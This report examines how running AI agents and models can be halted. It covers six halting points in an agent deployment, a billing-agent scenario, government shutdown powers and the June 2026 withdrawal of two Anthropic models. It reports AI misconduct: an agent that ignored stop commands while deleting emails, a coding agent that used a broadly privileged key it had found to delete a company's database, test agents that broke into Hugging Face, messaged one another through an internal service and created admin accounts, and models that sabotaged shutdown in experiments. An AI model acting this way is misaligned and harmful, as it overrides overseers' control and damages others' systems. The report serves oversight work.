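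A faulty security block might stop legitimate work, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A thief could use the licensing keys to issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips that depended on them would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends several protected backups and different keys for different batches of chips.

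Ansari regards politics as the main obstacle to remote shutdown. Many governments would refuse to depend on processors that another country could disable. Researchers have proposed sharing the authority among several countries, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. If every country had to approve each licence, any one of them could halt the chips by refusing. If only a majority had to approve, a halt would require enough refusals to prevent a majority.

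## What keeps running after one point is halted

The program that carries out the instructions of an agent's model usually runs on a different server from the model, often at another company, and the agent's actions take effect in databases, mailboxes and other people's systems. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent and finds that a halt at any one of them is incomplete.

### One coding agent, six sites

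Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to correct its customers' bills. The agent's program runs on a server the company rents and calls a model that a cloud host runs. By 14:00 the agent has emailed 300 customers about refunds and changed 2,000 billing records. The company's database is still running a job the agent started, which will change another 8,000 records at 20 a second and finish just before 14:07. A separate release service is due to publish the agent's new billing code at 15:00. At 14:00 an engineer notices that the refunds are wrong.

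| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer or cloud host | The answer in progress | The program, the database job and the release |
| The interfaces to tools | The company using the agent | New calls through the blocked connections | Calls under way, and calls through other connections |
| The program's server | The company or its cloud provider | That copy of the agent | The database job and the release |
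| The model's servers | The developer or cloud host | The model for every customer of those servers | The program, the database job and the release |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Nothing at present | Everything |
| The power supply | The data-centre operator or a utility | Whatever runs in that building | Whatever runs in other buildings |

No halt at any of the six sites takes back the 300 emails. The 2,000 changed records also stay changed until someone corrects them.

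Cutting off the model's output stops only the agent's next instruction. OpenAI does this to customers' agents that use its Astra models, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while a task that runs through a customer's own software stops. In the example, the database would keep changing records in either case.

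The company can block the agent's tools by revoking its passwords and keys. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so a job already running may continue until an administrator ends it. The agent may also retry, choose another tool or use a different route to the same system.

Ending an agent's program on the computer that hosts it works even if the model ignores instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent was trying to delete her emails. She had told it to ask for approval first, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its earlier context, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She repeatedly told it to stop, then had to end the program on the host computer.

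Experiments also suggest that a written stop command is unreliable. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless ones, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Ending the program from outside avoids the problem, but software that restarts failed programs may bring it back, and anyone with a copy can start it elsewhere.

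Stopping the model's servers to halt one faulty agent is disproportionate, because every other customer of those servers also loses the model. The agent's program keeps running and may fail over to the same model at another host.

Regulators have little control over processors already in use, because export controls govern only who may acquire them. Under Petrie's proposed licences, a chip would stop only when its current licence ran out.

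Cutting power to one building can also leave work running elsewhere, because the agent's program, the model and the database may be in three different buildings. If the operator cuts power to the building with the program, the company could lose the agent's logs while the database job continues.

### Calls under way and finished actions

The most direct way to stop the database job is for the database administrator to cancel it. Similarly, the release service can cancel the 15:00 release. Neither step requires touching the agent or its model. Perez doesn't present his six sites as a complete list, and the systems that receive an agent's requests are a useful addition.

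If the administrator ends the job at 14:01, the database will already have changed 1,200 of the 8,000 records. Some databases treat such a job as a single transaction and reverse all 1,200 changes when someone cancels it. If the job saves each record separately, the changes remain, and the company has to work out which customers they affect.

The agent's program can also ask a tool to cancel a call, but the tool may not comply. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes support for cancellation optional. It also requires both sides to handle a cancellation that arrives after the call has finished (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the Agent Client Protocol, a similar standard for connecting agents to other software, a program that doesn't act on a cancellation sends its normal answer to the original request.

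Some actions finish before anyone can react. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent did this in one call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the company's service was down for 30 hours. Revoking the agent's assigned credentials beforehand might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a key with broad access that it had found on a developer's machine.

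Railway, the cloud company that held the data, recovered the files, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway already kept storage deleted through its website for 48 hours in case a customer had made a mistake, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests, according to its *Undoable deletes* (2026).

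Perez proposes similar delays for other actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages, except where waiting would be dangerous. If the billing company's mail system had held bulk messages for an hour, the engineer could have cancelled any that the agent wrote after 13:00.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, halted an attack before anyone knew where it came from. Agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills had broken into the site's systems. Hugging Face's staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

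Hugging Face could protect its own systems in this way, but it could not stop OpenAI's agents. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests set off an alert while breaking into the company's own infrastructure. Investigators connected the two incidents the next day. OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

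OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities to halt the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied software packages. The responders took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day. The staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the managers in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were working together.

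The agents were exchanging messages through that internal service. Perez considers such a channel another halting point that was missing from his original six. On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

Accounts and files of this kind can outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group of agents would not have removed the keys or code.

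### Copies inside the developer and elsewhere

A developer's staff use internal copies of its models to write code, run tests and train new models. These copies don't depend on the public endpoint, so they can keep running after the developer withdraws a model from customers. The developer has to halt them separately and may not know where they all are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind much of the intrusion had been shut down. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic.

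OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how a developer can halt some internal uses and continue others. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. The pause that OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August covered only work that fell short of new security rules. It was one of several halts that OpenAI made after the intrusion, each with a different scope:

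| What OpenAI paused | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July incident; staff then cleared each type of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
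| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI moved safety research to the new secure environments first so it could resume sooner. OpenAI is the source for what stopped and when.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives a rare published figure for decision time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working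 for about an hour after the first signal, far longer than the PocketOS agent needed.

Copies at other cloud hosts also keep running until those hosts stop them. A stolen copy is even harder to halt, because the developer has to find the machines running it and then get their owner or a government to act. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing their encryption keys. These steps make future theft harder but don't affect any copy already stolen.

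### The order of halts

Perez's numbering of the six sites is not a shutdown sequence. He compares the problem to a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the very accident that operators are trying to prevent. An agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them. For the billing company, a sensible order would be:

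1. Revoke the agent's credentials, close its open connections and cancel the database job.
2. Cancel the 15:00 release and any other scheduled work.
3. Copy the logs to a place the agent cannot reach.
4. End the program and turn off automatic restarts.
5. Cut the power only if the earlier steps fail.

Revoking the credentials comes first because it limits further damage even if the program restarts or switches to another host's copy of the model. Saving the logs comes before cutting the power because a sudden shutdown could destroy them, and the company needs them to find out which customers received a wrong email and which records changed.

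Preserved evidence helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work in the July incident. Its responders had saved files from an outside account that the agents used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, which indicated that both companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files immediately, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

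Hugging Face also had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. A company that plans to use a hosted model to investigate incidents should have another model ready, since it may have to halt the first.

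An ordered stop takes longer than cutting power, and the delay could matter in an emergency. But the harm can end well before the procedure does. Suppose the engineer needs one minute for the credentials and the database job, one for the release, ten for the logs and one to end the program. The procedure takes 13 minutes, but the last wrong change to a record happens at 14:01. If the engineer instead spends five minutes getting someone to cut power to the agent's server, the database job in another building still runs to the end, and the faulty code goes out at 15:00.

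The objection is stronger when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds, as at PocketOS, or when the agent controls equipment that could injure someone. The engineer should then disconnect the program's server from the network first, or cut the power if that is the only quick option. According to Perez, standards for industrial machinery include one type of stop that removes power immediately and another that brings the machine to rest before removing power.

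A company can prepare for an abrupt shutdown by continuously copying the agent's logs to a system that the agent cannot change. If an engineer then has to cut the power, the company loses the last few seconds of the record instead of most of it.

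## Government orders available today

To halt a hosted model, a government almost always has to order someone else to act, because officials don't control the servers. The effect depends largely on who receives the order. A developer can withdraw a model worldwide, an internet provider can block it only for its own subscribers, and a government department can end only its own use and its contractors' use. Several of these powers come from laws on exports, purchasing or data protection that are older than today's hosted models.

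| Who receives the order and carries it out | Power | Trigger | What it can end | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | US "is-informed" letter | An unacceptable risk, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service | Exports of the model, possibly including foreign users' access | Immediate |
| Developer | EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | The model's availability in the EU | None in the article |
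| Supplier or user of an AI system | EU AI Act, Article 79 | The system is risky and breaks the Act | The system in one country, then across the EU | At most 15 working days |
| Developer, provider or user | Korea's emergency-shutdown request | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service | None stated |
| Developer or provider | Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | A serious incident | The system | None stated |
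| Service provider | China's power to suspend services | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | The service | The regulator sets a deadline for corrections |
| Government agency and its contractors | US supply-chain exclusion | A risk of sabotage or manipulation | Use by or for the agency | After notice, or at once if urgent |
| Chip exporters and data-centre operators | US chip rule of November 2026 | Large-scale computing for Chinese companies | The supply of chips | 90 days for existing services |
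| Internet providers or the developer | National block | A breach of national law | Access from one country | Varies |
| Parties to a lawsuit | Court injunction | A successful request to a judge | Whatever the order covers | The judge sets it |

### Export-control letters to a developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires companies to get a licence before they export certain goods, software and technology. Adding an item to its control list usually takes a published rule. BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter:

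1. Commerce concludes that certain exports pose a risk covered by the regulations.
2. It sends the company a letter listing the items and transactions that now need a licence. The letter normally stays private.
3. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.
4. The company stops those transactions until Commerce grants a licence, exempts some recipients or withdraws the letter.

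Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives a letter has good reason to comply before contesting it.

The letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that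 an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Export law also limits whom such a letter can cover. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but releasing it to an American there does not. In June, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could do so could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans.

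A letter normally binds only the company that receives it. If a cloud host runs its own copies of the model, Commerce has to write to the host too, or rely on the developer to ask the host to halt them.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's claim to authority plausible, even though he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a separate case against the Department of War. He thinks the strength of that claim depends on whether Commerce is controlling the model's weights, its answers or all use of it.

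Export law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

An answer that helps someone build software for cyberattacks might also be an export, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include such software. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. But to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, a claim Anthropic disputed.

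Commerce's weakest legal ground is that any remote use of a model is an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on these opinions since then, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence that BIS does lack it, but legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about an existing power.

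The law firm adds that the letter identified no controlled item for which the models were necessary. The letter also applied to every foreign person, while the military-intelligence provision names particular countries. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

Legion LegalTech, a US customer that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the letter. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond its powers or violated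 the Constitution. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, which may leave the court with no reason to rule.

President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, also from June 2026, did not create a clearer power. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework section states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order assigns security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead, and Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a halt to a running model. The order left Commerce's existing export powers in place.

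### The European Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, from the systems built on them, such as ChatGPT. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under Article 93(1)(c), it may request that a developer restrict the availability of a model, or withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

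The Commission may make the request where "necessary and appropriate". It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to decide or for the developer to comply.

The Act also leaves unclear what recalling a model would require. It defines recall only for AI systems, where the term includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already supplied. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer would have to stop serving a recalled model in the EU. The developer would also have to get cloud hosts to stop running their copies for EU customers, because Article 93 applies to the developer and not to its hosts.

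The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it. Perez examined forty instruments and found no other binding provision that applies directly to a general-purpose model.

### European powers over systems

National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Their powers differ according to what is wrong:

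| Article | Situation | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most; ban or restrict it if the operator fails to act |
| 80 | A supplier has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk | Order the supplier to meet the high-risk rules, and restrict the system if it doesn't |
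| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Order the operator to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets |
| 83 | A high-risk system lacks required paperwork or markings | Restrict, ban, recall or withdraw it if the fault continues |

An Article 79 ban can extend beyond the country that imposed it. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission reviews the ban under Article 81. If it finds the ban justified, every member state must restrict the system. Restrictions under Article 82 do not extend automatically, so a dangerous system that complies with the Act could remain available in other countries.

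High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Article 14 requires their suppliers to give a human overseer a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Perez notes that public authorities may not press the stop button themselves.

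Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles 82 and 83 are of little use until the high-risk rules they depend on take effect. Article 79 is more useful today because it can also cover systems that break a rule already in force, such as the ban on certain kinds of manipulation. No authority appears to have used any of these powers to halt a frontier service.

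Once the high-risk duties apply, responsibility may fall on a company that can't halt the model. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the original supplier's duties for that system, but the original supplier may still run the underlying model. The supplier must give the firm information and reasonable technical access, though Perez reads this duty as mainly covering compliance checks, not halting the model.

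### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct emergency power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown of a system to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to the system's developer, user or service provider, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

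The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it has no prepared way to carry out. It might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the function. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation, so this power is of little use in an emergency.

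Under Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems that were already operating have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authorities can suspend any of these systems that poses a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

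China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content when they discover it. Regulators can respond to violations with warnings, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators order it to suspend the service. For a service based outside mainland China, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical and other necessary measures", which could include blocking the service.

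Under the 2026 measures on human-like AI, regulators can also suspend new registrations before they order a whole service to stop. The highest fine, for violations that harm people's lives or health, is 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), so for a large company the order to stop is a much stronger sanction.

### The US government's halt of its own use

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, also announced that no business partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

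Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have halted far more than government use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. If they had ended their business with Anthropic, the company would have lost several of its main hosts.

The department relied on two legal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so the company challenged them in two courts, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the measures before her, and on 27 August she struck them down. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

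On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The designation rests on a 2018 law that lets an agency bar a supplier from its own contracts and from work its contractors do for it. The head of the agency must find in writing that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but in urgent cases the agency can act immediately and hear the supplier afterwards. The supplier has 60 days to ask the appeals court for a review.

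This exclusion stops the military from using Claude and stops its contractors from using Claude for military work. Contractors can still use Claude in their work for other customers, and the publicly available service is unaffected.

The two courts considered different ways Anthropic might interfere with military work. Lin's court found that the company could not shut down or alter Claude after the department had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. Both findings can be true, because the trained restrictions stay in the model wherever it runs, even if its developer can no longer reach it.

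### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

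Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together toward the threshold.

The rule could stop a running service only indirectly, because it controls the export and transfer of chips and doesn't authorise officials to switch them off. An operator that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs new American chips might therefore drop its Chinese customers. A Chinese developer could then lose the servers that run its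 model, while other customers of the same data centre could keep theirs.

BIS's guidance in May was gentler and did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The official summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) emphasises preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models, so halting models already in service seems to be a possible side effect rather than the main aim.

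The rule also does not settle the argument over model access. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule formally removes a never-enforced control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. Commerce could still try to control a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

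### National blocks

A government can order internet providers to block a foreign model's web address, which can end most local use without the developer's agreement. Regulators can also order the developer to stop serving people in the country.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Microsoft's Bing, which also used an OpenAI model, kept working there throughout.

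The block may have had little effect on people determined to get around it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing blocks, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

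The same authority acted against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, two days after asking the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, so Italians could still run the model themselves or use it through another company, even if DeepSeek's own service became unavailable.

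In January 2026 three Asian countries blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. The Philippines imposed a short block. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after Grok's owner promised better safeguards. Users with a VPN could get around the blocks.

These measures work in only one country because a regulator has authority over local companies and services offered to local users, but not over servers and customers elsewhere. The model keeps running, and the developer can still offer it in other countries. A block can have effects abroad if the developer changes its product in response. During the Grok dispute, the company restricted the editing of real people's images for users worldwide, though it was also under pressure from regulators in Europe and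 California.

### What courts can order

A judge can order a company to stop serving a model, but only after someone brings a case. In US federal courts, a party that wants a halt before trial must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once.

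A court order binds the parties, their employees and anyone who knowingly helps them evade it. A cloud host that isn't a party to the case might not have to stop its own copies of the model, so a careful plaintiff would sue the host too or ask the judge to name it in the order.

Courts have already halted other kinds of AI. Perez cites a 2022 case in which a Brazilian court stopped facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Judges can also order infrastructure companies to act. In 2010 Microsoft obtained an emergency order against the people behind Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. The company that managed .com addresses then disconnected 277 addresses the network used.

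Two lawsuits from November 2026 could test how far courts will restrict frontier developers. In one, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order limited to development would leave existing models in service.

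Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A judge who agreed could require better safeguards without ordering OpenAI to withdraw any model.

### The survey of forty instruments

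Perez searched forty laws, standards and company policies on AI for binding requirements to stop a system or service. He counted powers to order a halt, duties to carry one out and duties to build in the means of halting. Only seven instruments contained any of these:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's measures on generative AI and on human-like AI
- Korea's two framework acts
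- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

The proportion depends partly on how he counts. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and none of them contains such a requirement. If they counted as one instrument, the result would be seven out of 28. Of the seven, only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. California's much narrower act gives a company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content.

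Two other American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Neither law lets that authority stop the model.

Perez also concludes that no instrument in force covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply. This is accurate if it means that none of the forty instruments names them. But his survey leaves out laws regulating older activities in which companies now use AI, so it can't establish that governments have no power over this equipment.

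The claim is weakest for servers. Korea's government can send its shutdown request to anyone who uses AI technology or provides an AI service, which seems to include a cloud host that runs a model. The host would have to stop the model on its servers, even though the law doesn't mention servers. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity would probably not be covered.

The November chip rule, which came six weeks after Perez finished his article, lets the US government influence how data centres use their chips but gives it no power to turn them off. Texas law allows utilities to cut power to large data centres, but only to protect the grid.

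The Communications Act of 1934, a much older American law, may go further. It lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used this power against a data centre, and a court would first have to decide whether one that houses AI servers counts as such a facility.

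## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to both models. The US Commerce Department had sent the company an export-control letter that took effect immediately. Anthropic could stop the copies it ran itself, but Amazon had to stop the ones it ran on Bedrock. The order went from the Commerce Department to Anthropic and then to Amazon in about four hours.

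### From Amazon's warning to the letter

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also said that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

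Reports of Jassy's role conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised only general concerns. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon doesn't discuss such conversations. At least five other companies apparently also contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

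Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting. Cai and Haslett's Politico article, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026), describes tense calls on Friday between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

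The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. Herrera and Nolan's source said the company had no earlier sign that the government saw such a threat. Anthropic did not withdraw the models by 2:30 p.m., and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m.

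Two monitoring pages, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pulsetic's page of the same name, preserve Anthropic's status notice with the same time. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the one from AWS. Converted from UTC to Eastern time, they complete the sequence:

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials urge Anthropic to withdraw the models, by their account |
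| 1:00 p.m. | The government telephones and allows 90 minutes, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

### How long each step took

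| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| 1 p.m. call to letter | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Letter to Anthropic's notice | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Anthropic's notice to AWS's notice | 36 minutes |
| Letter to loss of access | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 p.m. call to loss of access | About 9 hours |

The government spent most of the time before the letter deciding. If officials began their efforts 24 hours before they sent it, the decision took about five-sixths of the time from then until users lost access. They seem to have spent that time on persuasion. Formal procedure doesn't explain the delay. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

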